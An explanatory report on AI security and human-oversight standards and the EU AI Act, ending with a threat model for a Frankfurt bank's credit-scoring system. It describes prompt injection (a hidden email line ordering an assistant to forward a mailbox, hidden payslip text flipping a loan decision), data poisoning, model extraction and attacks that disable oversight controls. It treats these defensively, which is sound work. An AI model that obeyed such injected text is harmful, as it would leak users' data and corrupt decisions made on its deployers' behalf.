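# Security standards for AI systems: preventing misuse, modification and abuse while keeping humans in control

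## What a security standard for AI is and who writes it

A security standard for artificial intelligence is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that states how to protect an AI system against people who would tamper with it or use it for a forbidden purpose. Related standards aim to ensure that people can understand, monitor, overrule and stop such a system. ISO and IEC, the two worldwide standards organisations, write both kinds, as do their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. The European telecommunications institute ETSI concentrates on security. The United States and China have their own standards bodies. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In the European Union, the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties for "high-risk" systems such as those for hiring or policing, gives certain standards a legal effect. Anyone who follows them is legally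 presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover (a "presumption of conformity").

Misuse means using a working system for a purpose that its maker, its owner or the law forbids or did not intend. A clerk who has the office writing assistant compose a fake invoice is misusing it. Modification, or tampering, is an unauthorised change to a system's data, model, instructions or settings. For example, an intruder might lower the score at which a bank's model approves a loan. Abuse means exploiting a system with hostile intent through its normal inputs, permissions or interfaces, as when a stranger sends an email with a hidden line that tells the recipient's AI assistant to forward the whole mailbox. Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, overrule and stop a system. A nurse has oversight of a triage program if she can see why it put a patient at the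 back of the queue and can move him forward.

Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. ETSI uses the terms "developer" and "system operator" for roughly the same roles.

The drafts do not match this everyday vocabulary exactly. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, defines cybersecurity as making a system resilient against "malicious third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, behaviour or performance. That definition covers the intruder and the email sender but hardly covers the clerk with a valid login, although the introduction adds that the right level of protection depends partly on "foreseeable misuse".

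### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has long rested on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The European draft takes its definitions of these properties from ISO/IEC 27000, which sets out the field's vocabulary. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people and processes authorised to have it. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete. Availability means that an authorised user can reach and use something on demand. In a hospital, these properties require that only the care team can read patient records, that nobody can falsify a blood group, and that the ward can open a patient's file at any hour.

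Of the three security properties, confidentiality, integrity and availability, integrity is the hardest to protect in a trained model. Machine learning shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting its parameters to fit data, rather than through rules that programmers write. An engineer can check ordinary software for tampering by comparing it with a trusted copy, but the same check on a model shows only that the file hasn't changed since training. If someone planted false examples in the training data, the model passes the check and still behaves wrongly. In *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, Cadzow (2025), who chairs ETSI's AI security committee, expects integrity to be harder to verify for AI because the data are always changing. In his breakdown of the machine-learning life cycle, integrity problems begin when data are acquired and curated. Training and deployment put all three properties at risk,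 while designing the model and building the software raise only generic issues.

AI models create a new way for confidential information to leak, because their answers carry traces of what they learned. An attacker with no access to a model's files can sometimes copy the model, or work out whose records it was trained on, by asking it enough questions.

Conventional software mostly keeps commands separate from the data it processes. A language model receives both as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were a command. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. They are direct when the attacker types the instruction and indirect when the instruction sits in a web page or file that the system later reads. The classical security properties describe these attacks badly. In the mailbox example, confidentiality is eventually lost, but the assistant's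 parameters, settings and stored data are all accurate and complete when it goes wrong. The definition of cybersecurity that CEN-CENELEC took from the AI Act's recitals fits better because it includes a system's use and behaviour alongside its security properties.

### From proposal to publication

According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, anyone can propose a European standard, but most proposals come from the members of CEN and CENELEC, which are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. Some come from the European Commission. Once a technical committee accepts the project, the members must stop national work on the same subject, a rule called standstill. Experts then write the text, usually in one of the committee's working groups. They decide by consensus, which roughly means negotiating until nobody maintains a serious objection.

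The finished draft goes to public enquiry. Companies, authorities, consumer groups and individuals can comment, and each national body collects the comments it receives and casts a weighted vote. A draft with 100 per cent approval goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee reworks it and submits it to a second weighted vote, called the formal vote. Each national body must adopt the published text as a national standard and withdraw any of its own standards that conflict with it. A review follows within five years. The prefix prEN marks a draft for enquiry, FprEN a final draft and EN a published standard.

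International standards follow much the same path. ISO numbers the stages from 00, the preliminary one, to 60, publication. A Draft International Standard (DIS) needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the national members that vote, according to a bulletin from ISO (2026), and the final draft (FDIS) then needs the same share in a confirmation vote. CEN and ISO's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement* (2026) lists the ways the European and international levels can share work: exchanging comments by correspondence, sending representatives to each other's meetings, adopting an existing publication, or developing one text in parallel.

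A harmonised standard, which carries the presumption of conformity, takes extra steps. The Commission requests it and appoints consultants to check how the draft maps onto the law. It takes legal effect only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné* puts average drafting time in 2024 at 3.1 years for a harmonised standard of European origin and 4.4 years for one based on an ISO/IEC text, with another 1.2 years for submission and publication. Without the consultants' reviews, the drafting times are 2.6 and 2.7 years. Starting from an ISO/IEC text therefore adds about 0.1 years without the reviews and 1.3 years with them, presumably because the text was not written with European law in mind.

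The AI standards still ran late. In October 2025 the two organisations adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package, meant to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Fewer people would therefore write these drafts. Outsiders can see little of the work because projects in progress are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

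Most people can therefore read and object to a draft only during the public enquiry. In Germany, this lasted two months for each draft, ending on 15 July 2026 for cybersecurity and 7 October for human oversight. Germany's national standards body, DIN (2026), sells the cybersecurity draft from €149.80, while ETSI's standards are free to download.

### Shall, should, may and can

Four verbs carry the force of a standard. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, set out the rules:

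| Verb | Negative | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| shall | shall not | A requirement; deviation is not permissible |
| should | should not | A recommendation |
| may | need not | A permission |
| can | cannot | A possibility or ability |

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement that binds only those who claim to follow the standard. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, an AI system "shall" have the technical capability to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. A provider whose system lacks this capability does not conform, even if it has a good reason.

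Laws use verbs such as "may" more loosely than standards do, and drafters have had to correct for this. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". In a standard, "may" would give the system permission to adapt, so the logging and cybersecurity drafts both use "can" and add a note that not every AI system is able to adapt. The cybersecurity draft is less careful in its introduction, which states that where a technique is not reasonably attainable, "the provider can apply alternative measures" if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. That reads like a permission, but "can" expresses a possibility, and a binding rule does not belong in an introduction. Providers who rely on the sentence and assessors who have to judge the result would both want the permission written with "may" in a numbered clause.

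Standards also have normative parts, which set out what a user must do to conform, and informative parts, which explain or advise. An annex can be either. In the cybersecurity draft, Annex A, which gives explanations, and Annex B, which recommends organisational controls, are informative. Annex D, on the assets specific to AI, is normative, so a reader who stops at the last numbered clause misses some of the requirements. Annex ZA is labelled informative, but it links the standard's clauses to articles of the AI Act. Bisconti and Galisai warn that if this mapping is vague, the presumption of conformity weakens and the risk of litigation grows.

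### Products, organisations and guidance

Standards differ in what their requirements apply to. A product standard sets requirements for a particular system, covering what protection it has, how its maker tested it and what the documentation contains. The European cybersecurity draft is a product standard. ISO/IEC 15408, a set of criteria for evaluating the security of products, is one for information technology generally.

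Product standards assume that two laboratories testing the same thing will get consistent results, which is hard with AI because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Bisconti and Galisai propose that where identical outputs are unrealistic, reproducibility should mean stable measurements under controlled variation. They also argue that a general AI standard cannot set pass marks for every use, since a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Standards for particular sectors would have to set those pass marks.

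A management-system standard requires an organisation to have policies, assigned responsibilities, records, audits and a way of correcting its mistakes. ISO/IEC 27001 does this for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* sets out a quality management system written for the AI Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about how a company runs its AI work, but it is weak evidence that any one of the company's models would withstand an attack, because the auditor did not attack the model.

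Guidance documents advise or inform. ISO/IEC (2026) published one in October, ISO/IEC 27090, with the stated aim of helping organisations understand the consequences of AI-specific security threats and how to detect and mitigate them. Such guidance can be very useful to engineers, but a buyer learns little from a seller's claim to be "in line with ISO/IEC 27090" unless the seller also says which measures it took.

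### The committees

Internationally, this work is the responsibility of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology, which divides its field among subcommittees. SC 27, created in 1990, covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy. It has 55 participating national members and more than 2,000 registered experts (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). SC 42, created in 2017, covers artificial intelligence. SC 42 set up a temporary group to work with SC 27 in October 2019 and was still renewing it in April 2023 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). At the April 2023 meeting, SC 42 also agreed to hold a ballot on a proposal for guidance on human oversight, and it kept responsibility for that subject.

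In Europe, the central committee is CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which has about 200 experts and five working groups, according to its chair (Hallensleben, 2025). Staff of the Commission's AI Office sit in on the working groups and assess whether the drafts answer the Commission's request, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. Human oversight and cybersecurity were separate topics in that request, and the committee assigns them to different groups. Working group 5 writes on cybersecurity, together with ETSI, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and JTC 13, the European committee for cybersecurity and data protection. Working group 4, on "foundational and societal aspects", covers human oversight. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) lists fundamental rights, professional requirements for ethicists and the environmental impact of AI among that group's other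 subjects.

| Level | Security of AI | Human oversight of AI |
|---|---|---|
| World (ISO/IEC JTC 1) | SC 27, working group 4: security controls and services | SC 42, working group 3: trustworthiness |
| Europe (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21) | Working group 5: cybersecurity for AI systems | Working group 4: foundational and societal aspects |

ETSI's Securing Artificial Intelligence committee first met in December 2023 and had issued 16 publications by May 2025. Cadzow noted then that ETSI had not been invited to answer the Commission's request for AI Act standards, so its documents come from outside the programme meant to provide the presumption of conformity with the Act.

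The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes frameworks and guidelines for voluntary use, such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. A separate organisation, ANSI, represents the United States at ISO and runs the ISO secretariat of SC 42. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Chinese national standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, and those with the prefix GB/T are recommended. China also takes part in the ISO/IEC work, and a Chinese expert led one of SC 42's working groups in 2024.

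There are good reasons to separate security from oversight, since few people know both how to poison a training set and how a tired operator interprets an alarm. CEN-CENELEC states in the cybersecurity draft that the draft does not replace requirements on human oversight. The contents list that DIN (2026) publishes for the oversight draft covers automation bias, which is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and the functions for overriding a system or bringing it to a safe state. But neither draft has a heading for attacks on the oversight functions themselves, such as an intruder suppressing the operator's alerts or disabling the stop button, though clauses under other headings may deal with them. A provider that divides the work between two teams the same way could leave nobody responsible for preventing such attacks.

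## Choosing the standards that apply

No single document covers both the security of an AI system and the people who supervise it, so most organisations need several. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on quality and standards, lists 18 published documents from CEN-CENELEC's AI committee and another 35 in development. The committee is also writing a technical report on how the AI Act standards fit together, which was about to go to public enquiry in February 2026, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

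Which standards an organisation should choose depends mostly on whom it has to convince. EU authorities must give some standards special legal weight. A corporate buyer in Singapore may care more about an international certificate. An engineer who wants to keep poisoned data out of a training set needs good technical advice, whatever its legal status.

### The main documents

EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is the easiest security standard to use today. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It applies to AI systems intended for deployment, including generative ones, but not to systems that academics build only for research. Its 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life: four principles for design, five for development,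 one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for the end of life, when the owner has to dispose of data and models securely.

Each principle has numbered provisions, most of them requirements for a particular role. For example, developers who share parts of a model must release cryptographic hashes, short codes that let the recipient check that a file is genuine. System operators must log what the system and its users do.

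Two companies can both conform to EN 304 223 and have very different protection. System operators have to apply controls to the risks they identify, but they may weigh the cost against their own "corporate risk tolerance". The standard recommends using independent security testers but does not require it. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate conformity, and a buyer would benefit from asking a supplier for the results of such an evaluation.

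ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on similar topics. It was published on 14 October 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (ISS, 2026). According to a commentary by the consultancy IsecT, the standard describes at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on what each one is, what damage it can do and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to the life cycle and to the assets they threaten. IsecT criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents and insiders. The standard also doesn't cover people who use a working AI system to harm others, so it offers little help to an engineer who wants to stop customers using a chatbot for fraud.

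Providers of high-risk systems in the EU are waiting for prEN 18282, a draft standard that CEN-CENELEC wrote to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which covers cybersecurity. The draft deals only with weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional IT security to other standards. According to its cover page, it is not a European Standard and nobody may refer to it as one. EN 18282 does not exist yet as of December 2026, so suppliers cannot accurately advertise compliance with it.

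The two management-system standards concern the organisation behind the AI system. ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, is for any organisation that develops or uses AI. EN 18286, from July 2026, is for providers, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard supporting the AI Act. The committee wrote it around Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

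Holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not satisfy Article 17. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had assessed the standard and ruled it unsuitable because its objectives and concept of risk differ too much from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. For example, a credit model that wrongly rejects a few hundred solvent applicants harms them, even though it may barely affect the bank's objectives.

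The British standards body BSI, which also sells certification, compared the two texts with Article 17 item by item (BSI, 2026). It found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on a strategy for regulatory compliance, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. The standard does have controls for data management, but an organisation can choose which to apply. The Act requires a provider to monitor its product after sale, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to evaluate its own performance.

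In the United States, NIST's work includes control overlays for AI systems, a Cyber AI Profile and standards for AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. NIST's documents are voluntary, but a contract can make them binding. They overlap with the European work. ETSI lists NIST's AI Risk Management Framework among the references for its first principle and NIST's classification of attacks among those for its third. The legal force of a standard from China's TC260 depends on whether its prefix is GB or GB/T.

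| Document | Status, December 2026 | Applies to | Force | Price | What following it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | In force since December 2025 | AI models and systems meant for deployment | Voluntary requirements | Free | A security baseline, with no legal presumption |
| ISO/IEC 27090:2026 (ISO/IEC) | Published October 2026 | Organisations that develop or use AI | Guidance | For sale | Little, unless the user says which measures it took |
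| prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC) | Draft | High-risk AI systems, and others by choice | None yet | For sale | Nothing formal yet |
| EN 18286:2026 (CEN-CENELEC) | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 | Providers' quality management | Voluntary, with legal effect in the EU | For sale | Presumed conformity with the legal duties it covers |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (ISO/IEC) | Published December 2023 | Organisations that develop or use AI | Voluntary requirements | For sale | A managed approach to AI, with no presumption under the AI Act |
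| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST) | Published 2023 | AI risks in general | Voluntary guidance | Free | Nothing formal, unless a contract refers to it |

### How a standard gains legal effect in the EU

EN 18286 has now completed the whole procedure, which begins with a standardisation request from the European Commission. The Commission says it sent CEN and CENELEC a first request on AI in 2023, before the AI Act was adopted, and an amended one in 2025 for the requirements on high-risk systems. The two organisations must report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

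Drafting and the public enquiry came next. In November 2025, Germany's standards body issued the English draft of EN 18286, which is 55 pages long and costs at least €143.40, according to the catalogue entry for DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In early 2026, seven Commission officials were registered as observers in the committee, with no vote and no part in the writing. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the AI Act drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

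CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The European Commission then has to assess whether a finished standard reflects the law, and its *General FAQ* describes this review as substantive. The Commission often hires outside consultants for such checks, but for the AI Act it decided to rely on its own staff, who use the consultants' checklist. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The last criterion is a poor fit for a quality management standard, which is about the company by design.

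The legal effect begins when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a policy tracker, identifies the citing act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and dates the effect to 14 October 2026. A provider who follows EN 18286 can now rely on the presumption of conformity, which means an authority must assume the provider complies with the law unless it can show otherwise. Other providers can demonstrate compliance in their own way, but this usually takes more work and leaves more room for dispute.

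The presumption applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption in terms of Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the system itself, whereas EN 18286 is about Article 17. When the standard was a draft, Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* only that it would "hopefully" confer a presumption for that article. Providers should therefore read the decision that cites the standard together with the standard's Annex ZA, which maps its clauses to the Act.

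The consumer organisation ANEC welcomed EN 18286 because it also addresses human oversight and cybersecurity, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the standard covers both as processes a company must have, so conforming to it, like holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, is weak evidence that a product is secure.

If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a cited standard does not satisfy the law, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If a finished standard fails the Commission's assessment, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards.

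### The deadlines and the late drafts

The delays in preparing standards led the EU to change the law. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that in late 2025 the Commission proposed applying the duties for high-risk systems only once standards and other support tools were in place. When a public law took effect would then have depended on how quickly private committees worked. A recital in the text that the Council of the EU circulated in May 2026 refers to the "delayed preparation of standards". The final amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

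According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU AI Act's duties for the uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

CEN and CENELEC had meanwhile tried to speed up the drafting. In October 2025 they set up the small group to finish six delayed drafts and decided to let a standard skip the formal vote if its public enquiry goes well. They said that in such cases they would address comments from the enquiry in the next version, which they would start work on immediately after publishing the standard.

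The cybersecurity draft entered its enquiry on 7 May 2026 and is still listed in the catalogue at that stage. The catalogue gives an expected publication date of 12 January 2027, just after the organisations' target of the last quarter of 2026. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If EN 18282 took as long, it would have legal effect by mid-April 2027, leaving providers of credit-scoring systems about seven and a half months to adapt before their duties apply. A formal vote or an unfavourable assessment by the Commission could use up most of that time. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is probably further behind, since the German comment period closed only in October.

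A provider can start from the drafts now, and most of the work will probably still apply to the published standards. The provider should record which version it used, because clause numbers and requirements can change before publication.

### The dispute over who writes the rules

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the AI Act standards are made. Its legal argument rests on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* case, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards and overturned the Commission's refusal to give them to two non-profit organisations, as Euronews (2024) reported. The group concludes that the public is entitled to know who writes the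 standards and who they work for. It wants the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents published.

At present, outsiders can see none of these. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting and cites CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, which everyone hears about at the start of each meeting. But the code forbids participants to reveal other participants' identities or affiliations without consent, unless the official minutes already do so. The committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations, the Commission said it did not have them.

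The European Commission argues that the 2024 ruling does not extend to drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect before it is cited. It also argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. Its reading of the ruling is reasonable, and the European Ombudsman herself noted in April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided the question. The Commission's position is less convincing as policy, because the choices that matter have already been made by the time a standard becomes law and the public gains a right to see it.

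The ruling is of practical use for finished standards. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, and EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October. Someone who cannot afford a copy can therefore ask the Commission for access, although a request takes time and does not give a right to republish the text.

The two sides also disagree about how much weight industry has on the committee. An anonymous article, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, reports that Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 committee members, of whom 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies, 16 per cent came from universities and 9 per cent represented civil society. The Commission cites a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together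 made up more than half of the experts.

Both figures could be accurate. An independent consultant might count as a corporate interest in the first survey and as an independent in the second. The people who answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness may also not be typical of the committee. Nobody outside the committee can check while the affiliations are secret, and the Commission acknowledges having no official statistics. A head count would also not measure how much time each side can spend on the work, which probably matters more in a process that runs for years and decides by consensus.

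The case for involving industry is nevertheless strong. Turning a legal phrase such as "appropriate level of cybersecurity" into something a laboratory can test takes people who have built and attacked AI systems, and many of them work for companies. Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but a much weaker one against requiring experts to disclose them, since disclosure would exclude no one.

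Groups outside large industry have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized companies, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU funds part of this work through grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC, which cover their work on standards of all kinds. But the Commission's evaluation found that the long process, the cost of taking part and a lack of expertise still held such organisations back.

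The Commission also points to the public enquiry as a safeguard, but the October 2025 decision weakens it. If a standard skips the formal vote, a valid objection may change only the second version, when the first is already in use and possibly cited. Some delay in correcting a cybersecurity standard may be acceptable, since providers without any standard would have to guess what the law requires. Experts agree less about what works for human oversight, so a weak first version of that standard could be harder to fix later.

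The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She also encouraged it to use its existing means to make their procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Ombudsman accepted the Commission's account of its oversight, although the headline could give the impression that the complaint succeeded.

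### A European bank's credit system

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt trains its own model to assess applications for consumer loans. The AI Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. The bank is both provider and deployer under the Act. In ETSI's terms, it is a developer, a system operator and a "data custodian", the party that controls permissions for the data and maintains their integrity. Most of the provisions in EN 304 223 therefore apply to the bank.

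For quality management, the bank should start with EN 18286, but it may not need all of it. Article 17 lets financial institutions meet most of the quality management duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, except for risk management, monitoring after the system enters service and serious incident reporting. The bank can concentrate on those parts of the standard and use the rest to check its existing governance for gaps. If it already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, much of the work behind it will be useful, but the certificate gives the bank no presumption of conformity with the Act.

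For security, waiting for EN 18282 would be a mistake. The bank may well train the model it runs in December 2027 on data it is collecting now, and it is hard to reconstruct later where data came from and who could change them. The bank would do better to apply EN 304 223 now, with ISO/IEC 27090 as a technical reference, and to use prEN 18282 to plan its tests. When the final standard comes out, the bank can compare it with the draft and close any gaps. The bank also needs conventional IT security, which prEN 18282 leaves out and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already regulates for banks.

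If the bank buys the system instead, the vendor is normally the provider, and the bank's main tool is the contract. EN 304 223 requires a due diligence assessment of an external provider and recommends ensuring that the provider also follows the standard. The bank could ask for evidence of conformity with EN 18286:2026, specifying the full number because the 2025 draft has been withdrawn. It could also require the vendor to meet EN 18282 within a fixed period after that standard is cited. The bank still has to arrange its own oversight of the system, because a vendor's certificate cannot show whether the bank's loan officers understand the scores or feel able to overrule them.

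### A general chatbot sold worldwide

The Commission's standardisation request may not cover a general chatbot sold in Europe, the United States and China. The request covers high-risk systems, and a chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful or popular. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, but none of the standards under the request is meant to give a presumption of conformity with them. The company selling the chatbot could still apply prEN 18282 voluntarily, as the draft's introduction allows, but would gain no legal advantage.

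EN 304 223 is the better starting point, since it is free, already in force and explicitly covers generative AI. It also suits the way such companies sell their models, because it requires developers that offer customers an API (the interface through which other software uses the model) to apply controls against attacks through it, such as limits on how fast anyone can send requests. ISO/IEC 27090 adds advice on prompt injection. Customers in many countries will recognise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which can shorten a buyer's questionnaire.

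These documents give the least help with customers who use a working chatbot for fraud or harassment, a problem the company will face every day. EN 304 223 recommends telling users which uses are prohibited, and ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks on the system rather than harm done with it. The company will have to write its own rules of use and build controls to enforce them.

For the United States, the company can map its controls to NIST's framework and wait to see which other NIST documents its customers put into contracts. For China, it should first identify the mandatory GB standards that apply to its service, because no foreign certificate replaces them.

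The company also needs a policy on what its customers build with the chatbot. If a European lender turns it into a tool for screening loan applicants, the lender can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the Act, and it will need technical information that only the chatbot company has. The company can prohibit such uses in its terms and enforce the ban, or it can allow them and prepare the documentation in advance.

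## Identifying what to protect and from whom

Once an organisation has chosen its standards, it has to work out what could happen to its own system and how much each possibility matters. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Technical protection must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider that has examined neither cannot show that it complies.

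Article 15(5) also lists what the protection must address where appropriate: data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components (model poisoning), inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) says the last term has no established counterpart in machine-learning research, and suggests reading it as flaws that let someone exploit a weakness specific to AI.

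The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, turns Article 15(5) into a procedure. Clause 5 sets up a framework, clause 6 covers circumstances and assets, clause 7 vulnerabilities, clause 8 threats, and clause 9 relevant risks. Only buyers can read the clauses themselves, but the contents list, the introduction and many of the definitions are public.

Suppose the Frankfurt bank's system reads 1,000 loan applications a day and gives four human reviewers a recommended decision on each. A language model extracts income and debts from the application form and from the payslips that applicants upload. A scoring model, trained on the bank's past loans, estimates the risk of default. The system can also look up applicants at a credit bureau. The reviewers make the final decisions, which the bank later uses to retrain the scoring model.

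### Circumstances and assets

Clause 5 has a heading on the relationship between threats, vulnerabilities and measures, and clauses 7 and 8 each end with a heading on the links between them. The bank should therefore be able to name the weakness each safeguard addresses and the attack it should stop. If a weakness has no safeguard, the bank needs to explain why.

prEN 18282 defines circumstances as short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk, and the environment as the long-term factors around the system. For the bank, a week when two of the four reviewers are on holiday is a circumstance, while its network and its customer base belong to the environment. Nolte and colleagues read "relevant circumstances" in the Act more broadly, as any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect cybersecurity. The bank should record both kinds, since the broader reading is the safer one if an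 authority asks.

Assets come under clause 6 and Annex D, which is normative. ETSI has a similar requirement in provision 5.2.1-1 of EN 304 223: developers, data custodians and system operators must keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how these depend on and connect to each other. An inventory for the bank could start like this:

| Asset | Entry points | What could go wrong |
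|---|---|---|
| Applicants' personal data | Reviewers' accounts, document store | Someone reads a stranger's income and debts |
| Records of past loans | Training database, engineers who label the data | The scoring model learns to reject the wrong people |
| The two models | File store, updates from the language model's supplier | An attacker copies or replaces a model |
| Instructions and settings | Administrators' console | An intruder lowers the score needed for approval |
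| Recommendations | Application form, uploaded payslips, credit bureau's data | Hidden text turns a rejection into an approval |
| Reviewers' screen and override button | Internal website | Reviewers see false reasons or cannot intervene |
| Logs | Administrators' console | Nobody can reconstruct an attack |

Connections between assets are easy to miss. Someone who steals a reviewer's account can threaten personal data and a few loans, but can also influence the next version of the bank's scoring model, because the bank retrains it on the reviewers' decisions. The reviewers' screen and override button belong on the list of assets so that someone is responsible for protecting them.

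The Act supports this item-by-item approach. Nolte and colleagues argue that because Article 15(5) lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model separately, a provider must assess each component and then combine the results. The bank would therefore need to test more than its scoring model.

### Vulnerabilities and threats

A vulnerability is a weakness, and a threat is something that could exploit it. The language model's tendency to follow instructions in a payslip is a vulnerability, and an applicant who hides an instruction there is a threat. The draft puts vulnerabilities first, which helps a provider find weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet but can also produce a long list of ones that nobody has a reason to exploit. Examining threats next helps shorten that list.

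A weakness falls under the draft only if it is specific to AI. To test this, Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that the AI model is replaced with software that follows rules written by people. If the weakness disappears, it is specific to AI. A program that copied numbers from fixed boxes on a payslip would ignore hidden instructions, so vulnerability to such instructions is specific to AI. A weak password on the administrators' console would remain a weakness, so it belongs to conventional security.

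The test works less well for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by questioning it repeatedly. A fraud ring could submit hundreds of invented applications to learn what the bank approves, and the same method would work against a rule-based system. The draft still counts model extraction among the confidentiality attacks it covers. The bank should use the test to sort doubtful cases and keep every attack named in the Act or the draft on its list, whatever the result.

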